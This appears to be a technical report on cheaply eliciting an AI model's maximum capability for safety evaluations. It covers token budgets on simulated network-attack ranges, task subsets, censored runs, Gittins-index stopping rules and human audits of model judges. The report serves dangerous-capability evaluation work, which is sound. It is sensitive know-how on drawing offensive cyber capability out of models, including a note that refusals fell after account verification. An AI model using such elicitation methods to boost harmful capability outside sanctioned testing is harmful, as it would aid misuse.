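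Bayesian optimization clearly beats random search on smooth numerical problems, as Ax did, but plain Bayesian optimization barely improved on random search among the 250 prompts in the HbBoPs tests. Li's agent needed fewer tests than random search but did not clearly reach a higher score, and it had a language model's suggestions, which random search lacked.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to a fair test for language-model proposers. Their three methods all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write prompts for another model, with three candidates in each of ten rounds. The simplest gave Claude the best prompt so far and a summary of its errors, then sampled independent rewrites. The second combined and mutated good prompts, and the third, SAGE, had agents write code to diagnose the errors. On AppWorld, the starting prompt scored 63.7% and the three methods reached 78.0%, 79.8% and 79.2%, in that order.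 The largest gap between methods is about three of the 168 test tasks. In the other two settings, the methods finished within 1.3 points of one another, and roughness did not predict which would score highest. Even the simplest method used error summaries and built on its best prompt, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would have come from rewriting prompts blindly and keeping the best.

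## Whether cheap runs predict full results

Successive halving, Hyperband, BOHB and HbBoPs all use tests that take little compute to decide which configurations get tests that take more. The *fidelity* of a test is how close it is to the full evaluation, and methods that combine tests of different fidelities are *multi-fidelity* methods. An evaluator can lower the fidelity by running fewer tasks, stopping runs early, or substituting easier tasks or a smaller model.

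### What a cheap test has to get right

A cheap test can give wrong scores and still be useful. Let f(x) be a configuration's true score on the full evaluation, g(x) its true score on the cheap test, and b(x) = f(x) − g(x) the part that the cheap test misses. If b(x) is 20 points for every configuration, the ranking does not change. The danger comes from differences in b(x). Suppose x* is the best configuration but x̂ scores highest on the cheap test. Since g(x̂) is at least g(x*),

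simple regret = f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ b(x*) − b(x̂).

If the cheap test underrates every configuration by between 5 and 12 points, the configuration that scores highest on it will have a full result at most 7 points below the best, apart from chance error. The evaluator can also safely drop any configuration that trails the leader by more than 7 points on the cheap test.

Evaluators rarely know such a bound, so they usually rely on a *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two tests give the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's τ is based on the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order, which is (τ + 1)/2 when there are no ties.

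Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ measure agreement across the whole ranking, but a search depends on whether the best configurations rank near the top. Suppose low-budget runs put 63 of 64 configurations in the correct order but rank the best one last. ρ is still 0.91 and τ is 0.94, yet successive halving would drop the best configuration at the first cut. This could happen if the best configuration needs far more tokens than the others before it succeeds.

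### When runs stop below the threshold

Suppose the full evaluation is one simulated network attack that no configuration can finish in fewer than 30 million tokens. To save money, the evaluator gives each of 64 configurations ten runs of 2.5 million tokens. All 640 runs fail, so they give no information about which configuration is better, and successive halving must drop half of the configurations at random. The best configuration has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving one such cut and a 1 in 8 chance of surviving three. The first round alone uses 1.6 billion tokens, enough for 53 runs of 30 million.

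AISI found such a threshold in The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, the effect was more gradual. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

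McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4) in one simple scaffold, which summarized older history and let the model submit multiple answers. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right. An attempt counted as a success if any submitted answer was correct. The last column gives the average gain from raising the budget from the top of its usual range to the tested limit.

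| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Tested limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
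| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, all six models leveled off within 16,000 tokens, so a short test would have predicted the results of a long one almost perfectly. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains from longer runs were large and differed greatly between models, so a short test could rank the models wrongly. Scores on TerminalBench rose little beyond the benchmark's usual token range, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

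The study also reused two sets of AISI results. In the first, ten models attempted 71 hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the limit.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. AISI measures progress by the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A correction for short runs based on last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

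The time a task takes a person also gives a rough estimate of the token budget an agent needs. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week of work. An evaluator can use these figures to spot a test budget that is far too small before the search starts.

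The figures are only a guide, because some recent models need far fewer tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest narrow tasks, each estimated at 8 hours or more, on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Tests like these produce ties near 100%, and successive halving can't choose between tied candidates, whether they score near 100% or zero. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for comparisons over time, because success rates without it are too high to estimate a time horizon.

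The models still performed differently on full cyber ranges. With up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI has since built harder ranges. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of the hardest range, Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. An evaluator comparing configurations of one of these models on Zero Energy could easily find that all the configurations tie.

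### When the early leader loses

When success grows by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, that amount can differ between configurations. For example, configuration A might gain 6 points and configuration B 20.

| Token budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 30% | 22% |
| 10 million | 34% | 34% |
| 50 million | 38% | 48% |

The curves cross at about 9 million tokens. With 400 tasks each at 2.5 million tokens, the evaluator would rank A first more than 99% of the time, and choosing A would lose 10 points at the full budget.

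McFadyen and colleagues found that one long attempt did better at small token budgets, while ten short attempts using the same total number of tokens, counted as a success if any of them worked, did better at larger ones. Averaged across models, the ten attempts overtook the single one at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only between 5 million and 10 million on TerminalBench. The ten attempts led by 72% to 66% on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who chose at 2.5 million would have rejected the better method.

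METR (2026) uses a similar crossing to measure AI research ability. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which human researchers become more cost-effective than AI agents at improving the same program.

Rankings of different models seem more stable. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) rescored finished runs of four models, with limits of up to $2.10 per run, as if each run had stopped at $0.80. On 39 hacking challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56% at the lower limit and 74% in the full runs, while DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76% and 86%. The gap between these two was narrower in the full runs, but the order of all four models was the same, as it was on a second test, which involved investigating attacks.

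Four models are too few to establish that rankings are stable, and the larger limit was less than three times the smaller one. McFadyen and colleagues covered a much wider range of budgets but do not report a rank correlation between them. Rankings of scaffolds and prompts around a single model could be more likely to change with the budget, because their scores are usually closer together.

### Using fewer tasks

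Cutting the number of tasks is the best-tested way to make an agent evaluation cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared rules for choosing a subset of tasks from eight benchmarks. Each rule picked tasks using some agents' results, and was judged by how well results on those tasks could be used to rank other agents.

| Tasks kept | Average Spearman's ρ with the full benchmark |
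|---|---|
| Those that 30–70% of earlier attempts passed | 0.91 |
| The easiest | 0.89 |
| An even spread of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Those that together best predicted earlier scores | 0.84 |
| A random selection | 0.82 |
| The hardest | 0.64 |

The 30–70% rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. It also worked when the test agents used a scaffold that had not been used to choose the tasks, with an average correlation of 0.93 on the benchmarks that allowed this check. Predictions of the scores themselves got much worse with the new scaffold. An evaluator can therefore use a subset to help choose a configuration, but still needs the full set to measure its score.

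The hardest tasks predicted full results poorly because most agents failed them all, but in a test for dangerous capabilities those tasks may matter most. A subset of medium tasks excludes them, so it would not show the benefit of a new tool that solves them. Some benchmarks also have too few medium tasks. In SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only 4 of 65 fell in the 30–70% band, and the correlation was 0.74.

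Agreement was even closer on other benchmarks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task subset that needs 17% of the runs and ranks 25 entries almost as the full set does, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.99 and a Kendall's τ of 0.94. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), 50 tasks from OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, gave a ρ of 0.98 for models that had not influenced which tasks were selected. The average error in the score was 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but 4.4 with 49 and 4.2 with 51, so some of the accuracy at 50 was probably luck.

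These correlations come mostly from comparing different models, and widely separated scores are easy to rank. Subsets were much less reliable when Luo and colleagues used them to compare scaffolds with nearly equal scores.

### Easier tasks and partial credit

Easier tasks keep models from tying at a score of zero, but they may not test the ability that the hard task needs. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks such as code generation or network analysis, then fail when they must link such tasks or recover from their own errors.

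Suppose an attack has ten steps. Configuration A completes each step 90% of the time but never recovers from a failure. Configuration B completes each step 80% of the time on the first try, but always notices a failure and tries once more, which raises its rate to 96%. A scores higher when each step is tested as a separate task with one try (90% to 80%), but B completes the whole attack more often, about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰) compared with 35% for A (0.90¹⁰).

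With partial credit, evaluators keep the hard task and score how far each run gets. AISI does this on The Last Ones by counting completed steps, so it can tell models apart even when none finishes. But some steps are more informative than others. A configuration that scans the network quickly can complete the early steps and then stall at one that requires reverse engineering, while a slower configuration might get past it. Published correlations between step counts and full completions are hard to find, so an evaluator should check the relationship before using step counts to drop configurations.

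Milestones also require someone to know the attack path in advance. Zero Energy has no planted path, and its solvers found paths that AISI had not intended. A configuration that found a new path could earn little credit under a fixed list of steps.

### Smaller models and harmless substitutes

Testing configurations on a smaller model saves money, but the best configuration may depend on the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that larger models gain more per token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. A scaffold designed for long tasks could therefore be the best choice for a large model even if it looks wasteful on a small one.

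Results from older models can mislead in the same way. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt of the same total size, while on average the three older models did better with ten. An evaluator who used the older models to choose between short and long attempts would have made the wrong choice for the newer ones. The comparison used only 12 tasks, so the result is suggestive at best.

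For hazardous subjects, an evaluator may want a harmless substitute that uses similar skills. Kassianik and colleagues did not design their attack-investigation test for this purpose, but it is a useful comparison because it involves defensive security work. Thirteen of the models they tested also ran the hacking challenges with the same $2.10 limit and did not refuse most of them. The rank correlation between these thirteen models' scores on the two tests is about 0.75, using the later runs for the GPT-5.6 models. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on defense but seventh on hacking, 18 points behind the leader.

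Part of that mismatch may come from the defensive test, which uses public data. Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing the security logs, so it may have remembered some answers from training.

A harmless substitute also avoids some refusals, which can make a capable model look incapable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9% on the hacking challenges when it refused 91% of the attempts. It scored 87% in a later run, after its provider had verified the testers' account. Other conditions may also have changed, but the first score was a poor measure of ability. An evaluator should count refusals separately before dropping a configuration for a low score.

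### Full runs as a check

The evaluator can test a proxy by running the full evaluation on a few configurations. When the proxy is a lower token limit, the full runs provide both scores, because their records also show whether the agent had succeeded by 2.5 million tokens. This works only if the agent does not know its limit, since an agent told that it had 2.5 million tokens might plan differently.

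Testing a few configurations can reveal that a proxy is bad, but it isn't enough to confirm that one is good. With eight configurations, an observed rank correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.95. Ndzomga suggests that five to ten fully tested agents are enough to start using a subset of tasks, but that about 15 are needed for the choice of subset to be stable.

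The evaluator should choose these configurations at random before the first cut. If they all come from the survivors, the check cannot reveal good configurations eliminated by the proxy. Random selection also gives slow starters a chance at a full evaluation. Suppose 5 of the 64 configurations are strong but look weak in short runs. Fully evaluating 8 random configurations has a 50% chance of including at least one of the five, and evaluating 16 has a 78% chance. If a full run uses 20 times as much of the budget as a short one, 8 full runs use as much as 160 short ones on the same tasks.

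### Extending the curve

An evaluator can extrapolate the curves instead of comparing scores at 2.5 million tokens. In the earlier example, A rose from 26% of tasks passed at 625,000 tokens to 30% at 2.5 million, while B rose from 10% to 22%. Extending these trends as straight lines on a logarithmic token scale correctly predicts 38% for A and 48% for B at 50 million tokens.

Noise makes this much harder. The forecast more than doubles any error in the measured rise and adds it to the error in the latest score. With 60 tasks per configuration, the standard error of the predicted 10-point difference is about 16 points. With 400 tasks it is about 6 points, so the forecast would still favor the wrong configuration about one time in 20.

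The relationship between budget and score may also be curved. A configuration that needs 30 million tokens scores zero at every smaller budget, so a straight line fitted to those smaller runs predicts zero at every budget. MIRI found that performance leveled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it studied, and a straight line would overestimate results past that point.

*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) combines successive halving with a Gaussian process that extrapolates training curves. On synthetic training curves, this made the estimated relationship between compute and performance much more accurate. Training curves are usually smoother than agents' success rates, so the method needs to be tested on agent runs before an evaluator relies on it.

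### Cut-off runs are not failures

A run that reaches its token limit without succeeding is *censored*, meaning that the evaluator knows success would have taken more tokens, if it was possible at all, but not how many more. Counting such runs as failures lowers the estimated success rate at larger budgets, and throwing them out raises it.

Suppose one configuration has 100 runs, 40 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 60 with a limit of 50 million. By 2.5 million, 20 of the 100 have succeeded, 8 with the short limit and 12 with the long one. The other 48 long runs continue, and 24 of them succeed later. Treating every cut-off run as a failure gives 44 successes in 100, or 44%. Leaving out the 32 short runs that hit their limit gives 44 in 68, or 65%. The correct estimate uses all 100 runs for the first stage and the 48 that continued for the second:

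success by 50 million tokens = 20% + 80% × 24/48 = 60%.

The calculation assumes that the runs with short limits were otherwise like the rest. If the evaluator stops runs that look hopeless, the remaining runs are better than average and the estimate is too high. If no run continues past 2.5 million tokens, the method gives no estimate of success beyond that point. AISI uses a related censored fit to estimate the length of tasks that models can complete at each budget.

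Recording why each run stopped also shows whether a larger limit might help. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts on TerminalBench ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1% did, and nearly all the others ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens alone are unlikely to help a model that has stopped producing new answers, although a different scaffold might.

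Another check is the slope of the score curve at the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the limit from the score at the limit, then divide by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a gain of less than 1 point as a sign that the curve has nearly leveled off. A rise from 40% to 43% gives about 10 points per tenfold increase, so that limit is too low to measure what the model can do. A configuration that scores zero at both limits would pass this check, so at least some of its runs should use a much higher limit.

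### Forecasting from cheap runs

Evaluators cannot yet reliably forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing forecasting methods. The roughly straight lines in its hacking results are averages over many tasks, and they do not show when a particular task will become solvable or whether two configurations will switch rank.

Until such methods exist, an evaluator should save money in the early rounds by using fewer tasks rather than shorter runs. Nineteen tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens each use no more tokens than 380 tasks that each run to 2.5 million. At a pass rate of 30%, the standard error is about 10.5 points with 19 tasks and 2.4 with 380. The 19-task test is noisier but still safer when success may come late, because runs that stop at 2.5 million tokens can't reveal a success that takes 30 million, however many there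 are.

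## Unequal costs and when to stop

Most of the methods so far limit the number of runs, which controls spending only if all runs cost about the same. Suppose configuration A answers in a single response at $0.20 a run, while configuration B works for hours with tools at $10 a run. The 3,840 runs in our example would cost $768 if they all used configurations like A and $38,400 if they all used ones like B.

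Allocating the budget by number of runs also splits it poorly. Giving A and B 100 runs each costs $1,020, of which $1,000 goes to B. With pass rates near 30%, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points. For the same money, the evaluator could run A on all 400 tasks and B on 94, which lowers the standard error to 5.3 points. Reaching 5.3 points with equal numbers of runs would cost about $1,550. When two scores are equally noisy, the best number of runs for each configuration is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per run. That would be about seven runs of A for every run of B, but here the evaluator reaches the 400-task limit for A first.

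### Improvement per dollar

The most common way to bring cost into Bayesian optimization is to divide a configuration's expected improvement by the cost of testing it. This works well on many practical problems, but it can waste the budget on cheap, poor configurations. In the example below, the best score so far is 30%, the evaluator has $500 left, and each test reveals a configuration's exact score.

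| Candidate | Cost of a test | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Improvement per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 50 small prompt changes | $10 | 30% | 1 point | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |
| A new scaffold | $500 | 30% | 15 points | 6.0 points | 1.2 points |

The ratio favors a prompt change, so the evaluator tests one first. That leaves $490, which is too little to test the scaffold, so the evaluator spends the rest on other prompt changes. On average, the best of the 50 prompt changes will score about 2.2 points above the starting score, while the expected gain from testing the scaffold is 6 points.

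*Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of example to prove that choosing by the ratio can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible policy. Dividing value by cost makes sense when gains add up, as when packing a bag with valuable items. In a search, only the best result counts, so fifty tiny improvements are worth no more than the largest of them.

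Ignoring cost can be just as bad. If the prompt changes had a standard deviation of 14 points, plain expected improvement would still choose the scaffold, because its expected improvement is 6.0 points, compared with 5.6 for each prompt change. The evaluator would give up an expected gain of about 31 points from testing all 50 prompts. Astudillo and colleagues' alternative plans several tests ahead within the remaining budget, which takes much more computation.

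### Pandora's box

A problem from economics suggests another way to compare costs with gains. In the *Pandora's box* problem, each closed box contains a reward drawn from a known distribution, and opening a box costs a known amount. The player opens boxes one at a time and can stop whenever they like, keeping only the best reward found. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the best strategy gives each box x a number g, now known as its *Gittins index*, that solves

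expected improvement of x over g = cost of opening x.

A box's index is the reward g at which a player who already holds g would expect to gain exactly the box's price by opening it. The player keeps opening the unopened box with the highest index, and stops when the best reward they hold is at least as high as every remaining index.

Rewards and costs must be in the same units, so the evaluator has to decide how much a percentage point is worth. At $100 a point, a $10 prompt test costs 0.1 points and the $500 scaffold test costs 5. The indices are then 30.9% for each prompt change and 32.1% for the scaffold, so the evaluator tests the scaffold first. If it scores 36%, the search stops. If it scores 28%, the best score is still 30% and the prompt changes are worth testing if money remains. At $20 a point, every index is below 30% and the evaluator should stop without testing anything.

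*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) turns the index into an acquisition function by using a Gaussian process's current predictions as the reward distributions. Weitzman's optimality proof no longer applies, because opening one box changes the predictions for others. The acquisition function still matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty.

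### How GittinsEval chooses the next test

A box reveals its reward all at once, but an evaluator learns a configuration's score gradually. GittinsEval, which Xie and colleagues published in September 2026, extends the index to tests that arrive in batches. It works as follows:

1. Describe each configuration's unknown mean score by a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The general starting belief is 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.
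2. Run one configuration on a batch of B new tasks and record the batch's average score, y. The method sets the noise variance of y to τ² = 1/(4B), the largest value possible for pass/fail results.
3. Move the mean to μ + (y − μ) × v/(v + τ²) and reduce the variance to 1/(1/v + 1/τ²).
4. Recompute the configuration's index, then run the next batch on the unfinished configuration with the highest index.

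For example, if a new configuration passes 6 of its first 8 tasks, its mean rises from 50% to 64% and its standard deviation falls from 20 points to 13.

To define the index, suppose the evaluator could stop now and receive a guaranteed score α from elsewhere. Let Vₙ(μ) be the value of the best plan for a configuration that has had n batches and has a current mean of μ. If each batch costs c, measured in units of score, then

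Vₙ(μ) = max{α, −c + average of Vₙ₊₁(new μ)}.

Once the configuration has run every task, its value is the larger of μ and α. The index is the smallest α at which stopping immediately is the best plan. It equals the current mean plus an allowance. The allowance depends on the batch's cost and the number of batches so far, but not on the mean, so a program can calculate all the allowances before the search starts. With only one batch left, the configuration at 64% would have an index of about 70% if the batch cost the equivalent of 1 point, and just over 64% if it cost 3.

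GittinsEval uses a separate, more cautious rule to choose which configuration to recommend. It subtracts one standard deviation from each configuration's predicted score on the full benchmark and recommends the one with the highest result. A configuration at 64% ± 13 points gets 51%, so it loses to one at 60% ± 3 points, which gets 57%. In one search on GSM8K that used the general starting belief, the recommendation changed 38 times with this rule instead of 139, and average regret fell from 4.8 points to 2.9. With a starting belief suited to the benchmark, the rule made almost no difference to regret.

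Under this method, evaluation should stop when the configuration with the highest index has already run every task. At that point, no unfinished configuration is promising enough to justify the cost of another batch.

### Tests on stored scores

Xie and colleagues tested GittinsEval on stored tables of scores, as Zhou and colleagues had done for UCB-E. GSM8K, PIQA and AlpacaEval each had 103 to 152 configurations and 805 to 1,000 tasks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had 57 subjects, each with 1,500 configurations (15 models with 100 prompt templates each). Every method could spend up to 10% of the cost of an exhaustive test.

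GittinsEval often reached near-zero regret at 1% to 2% of the cost of exhaustive evaluation, and its stopping rule typically ended evaluation at 1% to 10% of that cost. On the first three benchmarks, it reached low regret at much lower cost than BOHB and the Pandora's box method, which ran each chosen configuration on every task. On MMLU, it clearly outperformed bandit methods that ignore cost, such as UCB-E and SySRs, at small budgets.

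BOHB and the Pandora's box method sometimes did better than GittinsEval on MMLU subjects with few questions. For a subject with 100 questions, 1% of an exhaustive test is only 1,500 runs, or one per configuration. GittinsEval estimates each configuration separately, whereas the other two methods also use results from similar configurations. Sharing information this way probably helps when runs are scarce. A version of GittinsEval that did so helped most on these small subjects, but it was slower to reduce regret on PIQA.

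Some of the strongest results depended on information that an evaluator would not have in advance. One version of GittinsEval used the general starting belief for every benchmark, while the other used a belief matched to the benchmark's difficulty, such as 20% for GSM8K, based on average scores in the same tables used for testing. The matched version generally had lower regret, especially on hard MMLU subjects. An evaluator starting on a new benchmark would have to get that information from related tasks or a separate sample.

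The recommendation rule also accounts for part of GittinsEval's advantage. A simpler bandit method based on FormatSpread normally recommends the configuration with the highest raw average. When the team gave both methods the general starting belief and recommended the configuration with the highest predicted mean, the simpler method was competitive with GittinsEval and sometimes beat it on easy subjects.

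The tests used old models, and each configuration had a fixed price per task. Agent runs with the same configuration can vary greatly in cost, and the team lists modeling this variation as future work.

### What the proof covers

GittinsEval's method for choosing tests and deciding when to stop is optimal under three main conditions. The configurations must be independent, the beliefs and noise must follow the Gaussian model, and the evaluator may recommend only a configuration that has run every task. The proof does not cover the cautious recommendation of a partly tested configuration, or a search that continues past the stopping signal to a fixed budget.

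The first two conditions fit elicitation poorly, because configurations of the same model have related scores and the fixed noise variance is far too large when nearly every run fails. At a true pass rate of 2%, one result has a variance of about 0.02, but the method assumes 0.25. So it would react too slowly to a configuration that starts passing tasks the others fail.

### More than one objective

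An evaluator may care about what an attack costs as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose one configuration succeeds 15% of the time at $2 an attempt, another 40% of the time at $60, and a third 35% of the time at $80. The third is worse than the second on both measures. The first two form the *Pareto set*, the options that no other option beats on every objective. The first could be relevant to a misuser with little money, and the second to one with more.

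*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave a method for finding this set on a fixed budget. The method eliminates configurations step by step, accounting for what each costs to test. The chance of an error falls exponentially with B/H, where B is the budget and H is a measure of hardness that grows with the configurations' costs and with the inverse square of the gaps between configurations. The guarantee requires the evaluator to know the cost of each run in advance.

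Their other method is for a company that earns value from every request while still learning. It multiplies a configuration's scores on all objectives together and divides the product by cost, using optimistic estimates for both. Because it is designed to maximize value per dollar over time, it can settle on a cheap, mediocre configuration, so it is unsuitable for finding the most capable one.

### When a person has to grade the answers

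Grading is the main expense in evaluating some dangerous capabilities. A specialist may need an hour to decide whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, while a language model can grade them for a few cents. But the model's grades may be biased toward some configurations, such as those that write longer answers.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that judge scores alone cannot guarantee the right choice, however many there are. In their example, the judge passes half the answers from each of two configurations. The true average quality is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, but swapping these values would leave the judge's scores unchanged. Only human checks, or *audits*, can reveal which is better.

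Audits are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong, but choosing them that way makes the audited answers unrepresentative. The correction is to divide each error found by the probability of auditing that answer. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 answers. A specialist audits each of 80 clear-cut answers with probability 10% and each of 20 doubtful ones with probability 50%. In 8 audits of clear-cut answers, the specialist finds one that the judge wrongly passed, and in 10 audits of doubtful answers finds four. The corrected pass rate is

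60 − (1/0.1 + 4/0.5) = 42%.

Applying the raw error rate of 5 in 18 to all the answers would give about 32%. Every answer needs some chance of an audit, or the correction would miss errors in answers that were never eligible. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that randomized audits kept estimates valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. Better judges only reduced the number of audits needed.

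The savings vary widely. In simulations where an audit cost as much as 20 judge calls, Ao and colleagues found in an earlier version of their paper that concentrating audits where the judge's errors varied most cut total cost by about half, compared with auditing at a constant rate. Auditing 10% of answers was enough to pick the best of three customer-support configurations in all 40 trials, but the winner led by 17 points. Among six chatbots, some of them close in quality, the method picked the best only 32% of the time.

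Audits need fewer human labels when one label can grade every configuration's answer. Ao and colleagues ran four configurations on 385 banking queries and found that they disagreed on only 47. All four gave the same answer to each of the other 338, so labeling those queries could not affect the comparison. Finding a configuration within 1 point of the best took about 28 labels when sampling only from queries with disagreements, compared with 222 when sampling from all the queries. This works for tasks with a single correct answer, but a specialist judging laboratory instructions would usually have to read each configuration's answer separately.

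A cheaper judge can also be good enough to shortlist candidates. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini with a bias correction found 89% of the top candidates at about a twentieth of the cost of GPT-5.1.

### The price of a missed capability

Ao and colleagues' methods stop once they identify the best configuration with enough statistical confidence, but this doesn't establish how capable the model is. A near-tie can prolong the search over a difference that hardly matters for safety. If one configuration passes 5% of tasks and the rest pass none, the search could stop early, even though a better scaffold might reach 50%.

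GittinsEval stops when further gains in score are not worth the cost of more runs, so someone has to decide how much a gain is worth. In the tests where every run cost the same, Xie and colleagues' main setting treated 100 runs as worth one percentage point, or $160 at the earlier estimate of $1.60 a run. They chose this setting by trying three values on the same benchmarks. Making runs ten times as expensive relative to score stopped the search sooner but raised early regret. When runs were a tenth as expensive, some searches had not stopped by the time they reached 10% of the cost of an exhaustive evaluation.

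A company choosing a customer-service prompt might be able to estimate what a point is worth, but in a safety evaluation, the value of a point depends on what decision it could change. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model passes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the best score so far is 30%. An untested configuration has a predicted score of 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its expected improvement is 4 points, worth about $640 at $160 a point. But it has a 2.3% chance of reaching 50%, and if missing such a result would cause $10 million of harm, the test is worth up to about $230,000. If the best score were already 55%, the safeguards would already be required, so the test would be worth almost nothing for this decision.

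The 2.3% is a tail probability, and the Gaussian model is least reliable in the tails. The $10 million figure is even harder to justify. The calculation also leaves out configurations not on the list.

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that there is no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough. METR's standard is that another team should not be able to improve the score rapidly and predictably. This avoids putting a price on harm, but evaluators must still judge what counts as "rapidly". An evaluator who stops because of cost can at least work out the price the decision implies for a higher score. For example, declining a $500 test with an expected improvement of half a percentage point means valuing a percentage point at less than $1,000.

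## Dividing the budget among prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning

The methods described so far allocate money for running configurations that already exist. Someone first has to write the prompt, program the scaffold, connect the tool or train the model. These jobs take very different amounts of work, and an evaluation team may run out of expert hours before it runs out of money.

### Fixed and marginal costs

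Trying a new option costs F + n × c, where F is the *fixed cost* of creating it, n is the number of runs and c is the *marginal cost* of each run. The figures below are rough assumptions for the evaluator in the running example.

| Kind of change | Expert hours to create one | Computing cost before the first run | Effect on the cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | None | Usually small |
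| Tool | 15 | Little | Higher if the tool's output is long |
| Scaffold | 20 | Little | Much higher if it calls the model many times |
| Fine-tuning recipe | 30 | $4,000 | Small, apart from hosting the new model |

At the earlier estimate of $1.60 a run, a 60-run test costs about $100. If expert time costs $100 an hour, a prompt that takes an hour to write costs about as much as its test, while a scaffold that takes 20 hours to build costs $2,000. Successive halving doesn't account for these creation costs. Dropping a new scaffold after 10 runs instead of 60 saves $80 but risks wasting the $2,000 of work, so options that are expensive to create should get longer first tests.

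Because of these costs, the list of arms is also not fixed in advance. The 640 combinations in the first example exist only if someone has already built four scaffolds and five sets of tools. A fifth scaffold becomes an arm only after 20 hours of work, and the idea for it may come from watching the first four fail.

### A new option or another test

Bandit problems with *infinitely many arms* include this choice. At each step, the player either pulls a known arm or draws a new one from a *reservoir*, the distribution of possible arms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls drawing new arms "discovery", which competes for pulls with exploring known arms and exploiting the best one.

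The right number of arms to draw depends on how common strong ones are. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, assume that a new arm has a chance of roughly ε^β of scoring within ε of the best possible. For a 5-point margin, that chance is about 22% if β is 0.5, 5% if β is 1 and 0.25% if β is 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm draws

n^(min(β, 2)/2) arms for a budget of n runs.

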